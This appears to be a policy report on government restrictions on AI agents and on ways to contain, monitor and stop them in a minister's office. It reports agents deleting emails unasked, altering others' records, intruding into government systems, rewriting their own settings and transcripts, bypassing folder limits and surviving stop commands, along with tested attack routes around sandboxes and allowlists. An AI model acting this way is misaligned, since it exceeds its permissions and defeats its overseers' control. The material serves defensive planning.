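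The guidelines also sort uses by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. For "lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work", they rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. This is probably compatible with the March warnings about office computers, because the guidelines classify products by their general use, whereas the warnings concerned what an agent could reach in a particular workplace. An ordinary office agent becomes high-risk when an official connects it to a minister's mailbox, so a ministry shouldn't treat the lower-risk label as permission to use it.

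The guidelines can only loosely be called rules, because the translated text mostly sets goals, with no penalties and no starting date. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes them as requiring developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents. By September, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would have more force.

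This approach continued an older policy of putting AI into government under central guidance. Guidelines from October 2025, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had called for the orderly deployment of large models to assist government staff. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". That seems fair for the economy as a whole, but restriction came first in the state offices that received the March notices.

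Chinese authorities also treat agents as a strategic industry. About two weeks before the May guidelines, they blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The security warnings continued in September, when the Ministry of State Security cited OpenAI agents' takeover of a German programmers' wiki as evidence that the risks were evolving quickly, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

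### Hong Kong's instruction to civil servants

Hong Kong announced its restriction publicly. On 16 March, Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, said the Digital Policy Office had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks, according to RTHK (2026), the city's public broadcaster. He was worried about excessive permissions, data leaks and intrusion. The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) describes the instruction as applying "at the present stage", so the government can lift it without reversing its position.

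As Sun described it, the instruction covers only OpenClaw on networked government computers, not competing agents or civil servants' own phones. A general rule fills part of this gap. The Standard notes that departments must assess the risks before they install any software. The specific instruction mainly saves dozens of departments from assessing OpenClaw separately and reaching different conclusions.

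A ban on a named product is easy to understand but quickly becomes outdated. OpenClaw had already changed its name twice, and by March Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax had released their own versions. An employee could obey a ban on OpenClaw and still install MiniMax's MaxClaw, unless the department caught it in its own assessment.

Like the mainland, Hong Kong combined caution in government offices with enthusiasm for the industry. Its financial secretary, Paul Chan, thought OpenClaw could take over repetitive work and reshape the labour market, according to The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns*.

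HKUST, one of the city's universities, strongly discourages staff from installing OpenClaw on university-managed computers and prohibits its use for university work. Because the prohibition depends on the purpose of the work, it should also apply on home laptops, which an instruction about networked office computers does not cover. It is harder to enforce there because the university can't inspect those laptops.

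### Governments that permit some agents

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand the agents' access and independence in stages. They do not recommend a ban. If an agent performs badly, the organisation should withdraw some of its access. Until security practice matures, the agencies say, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, stressed his agency's support for AI adoption when it released the guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption*.

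The agencies also recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. Even an agent with a modest task may end up facing such an action, and a ministry would be safer treating approval as a safeguard for those cases than as permission to use agents for high-stakes work.

A task that sounds low-risk, such as managing a booking, can still let an agent change other people's records. In an incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described in August, an agent handling a user's booking request removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. An assessor should therefore ask what else the agent could alter while doing the task and whether anyone could reverse it.

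American institutions have made very different choices. In *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, Chen (2026) relays an NPR report that Senate staff may use ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but not tools that can independently open internal drives, email or Teams conversations. The Senate's rule depends on what a tool can do, so it also covers unreleased agents. Its weakness is that an update could turn an approved chat tool into an agent without staff noticing.

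The military has gone much further towards admitting agents generally. Its GenAI.mil platform lets users build agents that handle the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, co-wrote the advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks. The military has not followed that advice literally, perhaps because it trusts its controls or thinks the work justifies the risk.

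Federal purchasing rules can also exclude a supplier. AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Department of Homeland Security made public an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything other companies had built with them. The department had issued the order on 24 July. The order also bars new purchases, and agencies could request exceptions in writing, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. It responds to fears about a foreign supplier and doesn't limit what other companies' agents may do, so a buyer would need a second rule to limit them.

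Abu Dhabi is aiming to admit agents across its government. Its Department of Government Enablement wants more than 50 entities to form an "AI-native" government, and is adding monitoring, audits and a way to shut down systems that misbehave. Central control lets one skilled team watch agents in offices that could not afford their own team, but a mistake by that team could expose all of those offices. Al Maskari's account describes the protections the department is building but gives no results that would let an outsider judge them.

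Sweden's restrictions on chatbots are only indirect evidence about agents, but they show how a government can combine a ban with a substitute. On 26 October, its Government Offices, which support the prime minister and the ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers* reports that staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, and that some can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through a government-run platform. The main concern was that officials might put sensitive information into services that had no data protection agreement with the government. Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* describes the block as a way of steering staff towards approved tools.

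Pakistan has warned public servants not to share confidential information with AI tools, according to The Express Tribune's *Public servants told not to feed sensitive data into AI* (2026). A rule about data usefully applies to any product on any device, but it suits chatbots better than agents. An official decides what to paste into a chatbot, while an agent may open a confidential file by itself when looking for something else.

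### Hidden use

The most serious objection to a ban is that staff will use agents anyway and hide it. The ministry then cannot choose a safer product, limit its access or monitor what it does. China's request that employees report existing installations shows that this worry is realistic. In Sweden, an internal review at the Transport Administration found potentially risky uses of AI tools, including handling sensitive information, before the Government Offices imposed their block.

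An earlier restriction in Hong Kong shows how work can move to personal devices. In October 2024, the government barred most civil servants from using WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive on work computers, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong bars services like WhatsApp and Google Drive from government computers*. Many complained about the inconvenience, though they could still use the services on personal devices at work, and managers could approve exceptions. An official could therefore still discuss government business over WhatsApp on a personal phone. Under a similar restriction on agents, an official could forward documents to a home laptop and use an agent there.

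None of these cases gives a figure for how many people evade a ban, so a ministry has to make its own estimate. Let *a* be the number of officials who would use an approved agent, and *h* the number who would use a hidden one despite a ban. Suppose an approved agent has a chance *r* of causing a serious leak in a year, and a hidden one has a chance *s*. If the approved agent replaces hidden use completely, the expected number of leaks is *a* × *r* with admission and *h* × *s* with a ban. The ban is safer as long as:

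*s* / *r* < *a* / *h*

Suppose 60 officials would use an approved agent, but only ten would secretly use one under a ban. The ban then leads to fewer leaks unless a hidden agent is more than six times as dangerous as an approved one. If 30 would break the ban, admitting agents is safer when a hidden agent is more than twice as dangerous.

A sixfold difference is quite possible, because some models are far easier to hijack than others, and a careless user might leave the agent's control interface open to the internet. But an agent on a home laptop can often reach only the files the official has moved there, while an approved agent may have access to a whole shared drive. A ban that IT staff can enforce on office computers therefore prevents the worst kind of hidden use, in which an unknown agent runs with full access to the ministry's network.

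A ministry can also reduce *h* by offering something useful, as Sweden did, and by answering requests quickly. Threats of punishment may reduce it too, but they give staff who have already installed an agent a reason to keep quiet. It makes sense for a new ban to include a short period in which staff can report existing agents without penalty.

### Lost work and outside attackers

Bans also give up the time that agents could save on tedious office work. The saving is smaller than the length of the task suggests, since somebody has to check the result. Agents can also make damaging mistakes. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to review her emails and suggest which ones to delete. It began deleting them instead, and she had to shut down her computer to stop it, according to Asia Times. If a specialist in controlling AI can lose messages this way,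 a busy aide can too. Losing one message that a minister needed could outweigh months of saved time.

The objection to a blanket ban is stronger for work with public information. An agent that checks a ministry's website for broken links or formats published statistics needs no access to secrets, and an editor can easily correct its mistakes. Banning such agents gives up useful work for very little security. This is a good argument for permitting low-risk tasks, but it doesn't justify connecting an agent to confidential mail.

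Banning agents in the office also does little to stop an attacker from using one, since a rule about staff software doesn't patch servers or strengthen passwords. The ban still has some value after a break-in, because the intruder won't find an agent to command or the keys it would have stored. A ministry that banned agents and spent less on security updates as a result would probably be worse off.

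A very broad ban could weaken a ministry's defence. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models were less useful for this work. A ministry's security team may need similar help when it has thousands of log entries to examine. The ministry could exempt the team's work on separate computers so that the ban doesn't slow it down.

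Governments can respond to outside attackers by restricting the tools they use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. This may make new attack tools harder to obtain abroad, but it doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. An export ban alone would not stop an attacker inside China from getting these tools.

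### The decision for the private office

Admitting agents for general use is a poor choice for a minister's private office, where an aide's agent reads letters from strangers, can open negotiating positions and can send mail as the aide. An attacker who hijacked the agent could cause an irreversible leak, and a small office is unlikely to have anyone who can monitor the agent continuously.

Banning agents on office devices would remove the agent and its stored keys from the laptop. But that ban alone might tempt the aide to forward the overnight mail to a home computer, because the work would still have to be done before the minister arrived. The office should therefore also adopt a rule like HKUST's, forbidding unapproved agents for ministry work on any device. It can't fully enforce this at home, but the aide would at least know that forwarding the papers was not an acceptable way round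 the ban.

The government can only advise the minister's family. It could offer them guidance like Singapore's, which is to connect only the apps an agent needs, restrict its access to sensitive accounts, and require permission before it deletes or shares files (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). A family that follows this advice might leave the shared calendar unconnected.

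The aide may still have a good case for using an agent for some of the work. It could collect published speeches, news reports and official statistics for the morning folder, using a separate account with no access to the office's mail or shared drive. A person would then add the confidential papers. A hostile web page could still distort the agent's summary, so the aide should check important claims against the original sources. This arrangement fits the six agencies' advice much better than the present one, and it may save much of the same hour.

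Fixing diary clashes is riskier than it looks, because the diary shows where the minister will be. Sorting the mail is riskier still, because it exposes the agent to both hostile text and confidential information and lets it influence what the minister sees. The office should have people do both tasks for now. It could reconsider if the ministry later offers an agent with proper limits and monitoring, and if that agent does well in tests on the kind of mail the office receives.

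Somebody outside the minister's private office should decide on any exception, because the aide and the minister save time, while other departments share the damage if a negotiating position leaks. A minister may overrule the security team, but the ministry should then record who accepted the risk, what the agent may do and when the approval expires.

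## Limiting what an approved agent can reach

Suppose the ministry approves an agent for some of the private office's work. Nobody can guarantee that a malicious email or web page will never hijack the agent, so the ministry has to limit in advance what an attacker could gain. It can restrict which files the agent opens, which addresses it contacts, and what it does without a person's consent.

### Why limits belong outside the agent

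A limit built into one of an agent's tools doesn't apply to its other tools, as tests of three coding agents by Li and colleagues showed. In one test, which involved no attacker, they told Gemini CLI to write a file outside its permitted folder. It did so through the command shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

Limits in the agent program's own settings aren't much safer. All three agents could rewrite their settings files when run in the most permissive mode, although the researchers did not show that the programs then obeyed the altered settings.

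Network checks had the same gap. The web tools built into Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which server they are contacting, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. When the researchers let a model choose its own actions, it reached the server in all five runs with Codex CLI and in one of five with Gemini CLI. With Claude Code the model never tried, but no barrier would have stopped it, so a different task or a hostile email could change that result.

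Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. A defence must check every request, be impossible for the program it controls to alter, and be simple enough for someone to verify. Rules written into a prompt met none of these criteria, while a sandbox enforced by the host computer met all three. A firewall on a separate machine should also do well, provided the agent has no other connection and no access to the firewall's rules.

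The operating system and the network can't enforce every limit on an agent. If an agent is allowed to send mail, for example, a firewall can't distinguish a proper reply from one that leaks a negotiating position. The mail server has to prevent such leaks, either by refusing to send anything from the agent's account or by holding each message until a person releases it.

The full results of Li and colleagues' comparison of 116 operating-system mechanisms help to explain why so much protection has to come from outside.

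| Result | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Weakened | 26 | Exists, but depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids | A folder limit in the file tool alone |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Changed | 14 | Exists, but behaves differently | Resuming a session restores its text, not its full state |

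Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections. All four, including sandboxing, work at the boundary between the agent and the computer. The weakened mechanisms are the most likely to mislead a buyer, because the product appears to have the protection. The missing mechanisms include all six that limit resource use and five of the six for networking. Experiments on 25 mechanisms changed two verdicts from missing to weakened. If the verdicts based on analysis alone changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing.

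### Eight steps in order

The order of the steps matters because some depend on others. An administrator can't give the agent narrower access than the aide has while the agent logs in as the aide, and nobody can write a sensible list of connections before deciding what the agent is for.

| Step | What it limits | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate identity | A hijacker's ability to act as the aide | Another account to manage, and some services accept only human users | Work gets done while the agent's own account shows no activity |
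| 2. Minimal, expiring access | What a hijacked or out-of-scope agent can open, and how long a stolen key works | Jobs fail when access is too narrow or runs out | The agent opens files unrelated to its task, or an old key still works |
| 3. Dedicated machine or sandbox | Damage from a hijack, a malicious skill or a corrupted update | Another machine to patch, and files to move in and out | Files or programs change outside the permitted area |
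| 4. Permitted connections | Theft, further downloads and intrusions into other people's systems | Research stops at unlisted sites | Traffic reaches an unlisted address, or an approved site receives unusually large amounts |
| 5. Vetted skills | A corrupted supplier's access through skills | Slow reviews and fewer features | A skill's files no longer match the approved copy |
| 6. Human approval | Irreversible actions by a hijacked or out-of-scope agent | Staff time and delay | Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds |
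| 7. Logs out of the agent's reach | How long an intrusion by any route stays hidden | Storage, and another collection of sensitive text to protect | The mail or file server records an action that the agent's log lacks |
| 8. A means of stopping the agent | How long a misbehaving agent can continue | Half-finished work, and someone on call | Activity continues after the stop |

These steps reduce what an attacker's own agent can find on the aide's laptop, but they don't keep that agent out of the ministry.

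### An identity and access of its own

Giving an agent its own identity separates its actions from the employee's in logs, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted register. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register, and administrators should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. The ministry could also record the person responsible for each agent, so the security team knows whom to call.

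Once the agent has an account, an administrator can give it less access than its user has. In FedScoop's example, a purchasing specialist can open several document stores, but an agent that summarises documents in one of them may need only to read a particular set. It doesn't need permission to change records or search elsewhere. The six agencies warn against letting a calendar agent see everyone's meetings when its task concerns only one person's. They also want systems to check the agent's permission at each request.

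A stolen login token is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA finalised guidance on protecting such tokens in September 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors stole a signing key, forged tokens with it and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short token lifetimes would probably not have stopped them, since they could keep issuing new tokens while they held the key. The provider has to protect that key, and the ministry has to watch for logins it can't explain.

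The server that issues a token should also decide when the token has expired. In Li and colleagues' tests, all three agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An agent that checked its own deadlines could therefore keep using access that should have ended.

### A separate machine and a short list of connections

Running the agent in its own folder on the aide's laptop gives little protection if it still runs under the aide's user account. Li and colleagues found that under Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, one program could read the environment variables of another program run by the same user. These settings often include passwords and keys. When the researchers asked a model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time, but the researchers attribute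 this to the model and not to any protection in Gemini CLI itself.

A dedicated computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) avoids this because the aide's other programs aren't there. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally and suggests strict sandboxes for them, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* on the Japanese IT site @IT. An administrator can easily defeat a sandbox by sharing the aide's whole home folder with it for convenience, because a hijacker can then find the same documents the agent can.

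A firewall or gateway outside the sandbox should hold the list of permitted connections and block everything else. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same controls to web browsing, shell commands, email and messaging, because otherwise an attacker can switch to whichever channel remains open.

Even if the ministry approves only a short list of services, an agent can reach much of the internet through any of them that fetches other pages for its visitors. The agents that tried to break into government sites in 2026 sent some of their requests through two such services, a link scanner and a web archive. Messaging apps that fetch link previews can similarly let an agent send data to sites outside the list.

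### What the defences stopped in tests

Pirch and colleagues grouped their 16 attacks by the defence that should stop them, so readers can compare the defences as well as the products. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Defence | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and downloaded programs run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
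| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxing has the best record. Only two of the 15 attacks in that group succeeded against the three agents that used it, and the researchers blame minor mistakes for both. One let the attacker change IronClaw's configuration, and the other revealed NemoClaw's system prompt. Nanobot blocked all five attacks, but only after the researchers switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. A ministry that installed Nanobot with the default settings might get much worse results.

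NemoClaw was the only agent that stopped the attacker from fetching an arbitrary web page. It still sent an unauthorised message, because it was allowed to connect to the messaging service. Filtering by address can't prevent this kind of misuse, so the ministry would also need to control whom the agent may message.

A sandbox around the whole agent did not separate the agent's users or skills from one another. NemoClaw failed all five tests of separation, just as OpenClaw did. The private office should therefore have its own agent, even if sharing one with the press office would be cheaper.

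A better model can block some attacks that the software would allow. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded. But they didn't adapt their prompts to that model, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the protections already found in different agents would improve security without any new research. Ministries could ask for this combination when they buy agents.

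### Skills, logs and a way to stop the agent

A skill with approved text can still be dangerous if it can change the tools around it. Pirch and colleagues describe how a skill could overwrite a helper script, or change the setting that determines where the computer looks for programs. The agent would then run a fake tool in place of the trusted one. The remedy is to make approved tools read-only and let only an administrator add new ones. The six agencies also recommend plain, standard descriptions for tools, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

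The agent's own record can't be the main log, because Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their session transcripts in their most permissive mode. Li and colleagues call for a log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones. The six agencies likewise want agents to run without write access to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete a log before the system carries it out. These logs can become very large, because agents produce long and repetitive text, and they may contain text from the documents that the ministry is trying to protect.

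The ministry should be able to stop an agent without the agent program's help. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI stopped the task correctly. A scheduled task can also survive after someone closes a session and resumes it later.

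To stop an agent reliably, the security team needs to shut down its virtual machine, disable its account, cancel its tokens and block its network connection. Each step covers for a failure in another, because a copied token, for example, still works after the machine is off. The team should practise the shutdown on an ordinary working day and check whether any of the agent's activity continues.

### Where the guidance goes further than the products

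The six agencies recommend some measures that NIST still treated as open questions a few months earlier. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to link its actions to a person's approval. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of material that an agent has combined, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. A minister's morning folder raises this problem, because documents that are harmless separately can reveal a plan when combined.

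In May, the six agencies recommended least privilege, comprehensive logs and clear responsibility. These aims are sensible, but the agencies don't explain how to predict what access an agent will need. They acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature.

NIST received more than 600 responses to its February paper and published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, with minimal and temporary access and a record it can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The principles are close to the six agencies' advice, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every one.

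Permissions inside the agent fall far short of what the six agencies recommend. The agencies want separate roles for agents that read, coordinate and act, and an expiry on any authority that one agent passes to another. In all 45 runs of Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent had the same ability as its parent to write outside the permitted folder. Pirch and colleagues found that fine-grained permissions were uncommon. Even IronClaw, the version rewritten for security, offered only four broad permissions.

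A ministry can make up for some missing features with its own systems. It can keep an external log whatever the product offers, for example, but it can't easily add a way to trace each action to the email or web page that prompted it. Li and colleagues list such tracing among the unsolved problems.

Other recommendations protect against less than they seem to. The six agencies want an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running the expected code. This would help against a corrupted update made outside the supplier's normal process, but a hijacked agent would still pass the test because it runs the code its makers wrote.

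American agencies also lack an agent-specific version of SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only draft it offers is an outline for predictive AI. (An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking for comments on its agent-identity project, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The demonstration it outlined in September concerns software development, not tasks such as handling a minister's correspondence.

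Before this work is finished, a ministry can check which recommendations its existing accounts, firewalls and servers already enforce, and ask the vendor about the rest. If the vendor can't supply a protection, the ministry should compensate by giving the agent less access.

### The dispute over human approval

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, American officials disagreed about human approval of agents' actions. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be "in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited help from contractors. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring to contain any mistakes.

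Rojas also said he would not give an agent his own privileges, because current models aren't mature enough without strong protections around them. Both officials wanted limits, and they disagreed mainly about whether a person or a technical barrier should stop a bad action. Their agencies' work may explain some of the difference. Phogat was concerned about law-enforcement and personal information leaving his agency's networks, since one wrong disclosure could be permanent.

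One reason to require human approval is that a person may notice problems that a technical rule can't detect. A mail server can check only that an approved account is writing to an approved address, while an aide may know that the minister hasn't yet agreed to the offer in the message. The person can also take responsibility, which matters if a court or parliament later asks who made the decision.

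The main objection is approval fatigue. According to @IT, NIST compared it in an August post to the way people come to accept repeated login prompts on their phones. NIST also warned that heavy reliance on approval can weaken accountability, since the record shows that a person agreed to something they may not have read. This warning and the similar one from Pirch and colleagues are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements of how many bad actions reviewers catch or how quickly their attention declines.

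When the time for approvals is fixed, more requests leave less time to check each one. An aide with half an hour can spend three minutes on each of ten requests, but only six seconds on each of 300. Six seconds is enough to read a recipient's name, but not to compare an attachment with the original.

The ministry should also connect the reviewer's refusal button to the means of stopping the agent, at least for requests that have no innocent explanation. Suppose a reviewer catches nine bad requests in ten, and a hijacked agent makes ten bad requests. If the agent may continue after each refusal, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the first refusal shuts the agent down, the chance is 10%.

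Software can do some of the reviewing, but the evidence for automated reviewers is also limited. Li and colleagues tested model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. When the reviewing model crashed or gave a garbled answer, both programs blocked the action, which is safer than allowing it. The reviewers approved almost all the harmless actions they saw, but the researchers didn't test whether they would reject harmful ones. Both reviewers also read text written by the agent under review, so a hijacker could try to persuade the reviewer in the same way they persuaded the agent.

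The six agencies recommend requiring approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions, and by a person as well for high-risk ones. They say system designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. NIST's August post gives the example of a "flight plan", in which a person approves the range of permitted actions before the task begins. An aide might approve reading 12 named websites and writing one document, and the surrounding systems would block anything else. This reduces approval requests and partly reconciles the two officials' positions, but it works only for tasks the aide can describe in advance.

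A ministry's security team could test the ministry's reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as sending a dummy document to an unknown address. If reviewers approve several of these in a month, the ministry should reduce the number of requests or remove the agent's ability to perform the action.

### The private-office agent, configured twice

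In the loose configuration, the aide installs the agent on the work laptop and accepts the defaults. The agent uses the aide's login and can read mail and shared files, contact any website and install skills from a public marketplace, all without asking for approval. It keeps its log on the same laptop.

The tight configuration builds on the arrangement suggested earlier. The agent only collects public material for the morning folder, and it has its own account with no access to the office's mail, diary or shared drive. The agent runs on a virtual machine that the ministry resets every evening. It can read news, parliamentary and statistics sites on an approved list, and it can write plain-text summaries to one folder. A gateway on another machine enforces the list and keeps the log.

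| What a hijacker might want | Loose configuration | Tight configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential papers | Everything the aide can open | None, unless someone puts them in the agent's folder |
| The minister's diary | All of it | None |
| The office's authority | Can send mail as the aide | No mail account |
| Stored keys | Keys for mail, online services and the model, and possibly other programs' secrets | Short-lived access to the model and one folder |
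| A way to send data out | Any website, email or messaging app | Approved sites and the model provider, with little worth sending |
| A lasting foothold | Memory, settings, scheduled tasks and skills | Whatever survives the evening reset, mainly the saved summaries |
| Other computers | Whatever the laptop can reach on the office network | None, unless the sandbox or gateway fails |
| Influence over the minister | Can hide mail and change briefing papers | Can distort a summary of public material |

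The aide still has to check the tight version's summaries against their sources, because an approved site can contain hostile text. The choice of topics could also reveal the minister's interests to the model provider, even though all the material is public.

The office loses most of the help that made the original agent attractive. The aide again has to sort the overnight mail, draft replies and fix diary clashes, and nobody can ask the agent to compare a published speech with a confidential draft. Research will sometimes stop because a useful page isn't on the list. A new skill may take days to approve, and the aide may no longer need it by then.

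The ministry could recover some of this work with a second agent that only sorts mail. It would read a copy of the inbox and suggest an order, using a model on the ministry's own servers, with no web access and no ability to send, move or delete anything. It would have access to private data and untrusted content, two of Willison's three conditions for theft, but not the third, an outgoing channel. A hostile email could still make the agent rank an urgent message last, so the aide would need to look through the whole inbox, which would take up part of the time the agent saved.

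Diary clashes are harder to hand back safely. An agent that saw only whether each hour was free or busy could propose new times without learning whom the minister was meeting or where. But it couldn't judge which meeting mattered more, which is usually the hard part of resolving a clash. The aide would still have to choose, and would probably want to make the change personally.

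## Detecting, reporting and answering an intrusion

Limits on an agent's access reduce the damage it can do, but somebody still has to notice when it goes wrong. Suppose the private office has kept its loosely configured agent, and the file server shows the aide's account opening 300 documents while the aide was in a meeting. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, or a supplier may have corrupted it. An intruder's own agent may be using the aide's stolen password. Or the aide's agent may simply be overdoing an ordinary request. The security team can start work before it knows which, in roughly this order:

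1. Stop the agent from outside, by disconnecting its computer and disabling its account.
2. Revoke every credential that it held or could have read.
3. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and its recent conversations to a place that neither the agent nor the aide's account can alter.
4. Trace what it read, changed and sent.
5. Decide which of the four routes the intrusion took.
6. Notify everyone who needs to act.

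Disconnecting a running computer from the network is better than switching it off, because its working memory may hold the text that the model was handling. The ministry resets the tightly configured agent's virtual machine every evening, and the reset will wipe much of the evidence unless the team suspends the schedule.

Notification is last on the list but should begin within hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had waited to report its agents' intrusions because it wanted more facts, and had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The ministry's first message could give only the account, the time and what the team has blocked.

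### Tracing an agent that acted as an official

Because the agent logs in as the aide, the file server's log shows the same user whether the agent, the aide or an intruder with the aide's password is logged in. The login is valid, so it may not set off an alarm. In *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026), an executive at the security company Trellix advises buyers of AI-powered defences to demand concrete evidence that a product can detect misuse of a valid credential.

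Investigators have to use indirect evidence to tell the aide's actions from the agent's. Speed is one clue, since nobody can open 300 documents by hand in two minutes. Calendar entries, door records and the operating system's record of how each program was started can also help. These clues are much weaker if the agent opens only three documents during an ordinary morning, and those three may be the ones a spy wanted.

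It is harder to tell which files an agent read than which ones it changed. The team can find an altered briefing paper by comparing it with a backup, but reading a file doesn't change its contents, and many systems don't record reads. Unless a log that the agent couldn't alter shows otherwise, the team should assume that the agent read everything it could open.

The agent's own account of what it did is unreliable, because it may still have hostile instructions in its memory. It may also have rewritten its transcript. The model provider may hold a better copy of the conversation, so the ministry should ask the provider to preserve that copy before it is routinely deleted.

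To find the cause of a hijack, the team can start from the first action the aide can't explain and check what the agent had read before it. If the source was an email, searching other inboxes for the same wording will show who else received it. The agent may have read the instruction days earlier and saved it, so the team may have to look beyond recent material.

When Services Australia staff investigated an OpenAI agent's access to their Medicare statistics portal, they could check their logs against OpenAI's own explanation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI explained by email that its model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account, and had created a small test file. This help was unusual, since a ministry investigating a criminal's agent would have only its own records.

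The evidence usually favours one route before it proves any.

| Route | Early sign | Another possible explanation | Who else to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | The agent read outside text shortly before its first odd action | The aide made an unusual request | Offices that received the same text |
| Corrupted supplier | Several offices see the same behaviour after an update | Someone sent all of them one hostile email | Every office that uses the product |
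| Attacker-operated agent | The account logs in from an unfamiliar address after many failed attempts | A developer's test agent has strayed | Bodies with the same weakness, and the police |
| Out-of-scope agent | The actions all relate to one harmless question | An intruder is hiding among ordinary requests | The developer, and the owners of other systems it reached |

### India's advisory of October 2026

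On 15 October, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory on AI agents as attackers and rated it critical. AI developers had told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that the agents read business records, including personal data. They used credentials exposed in application settings and public code, and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

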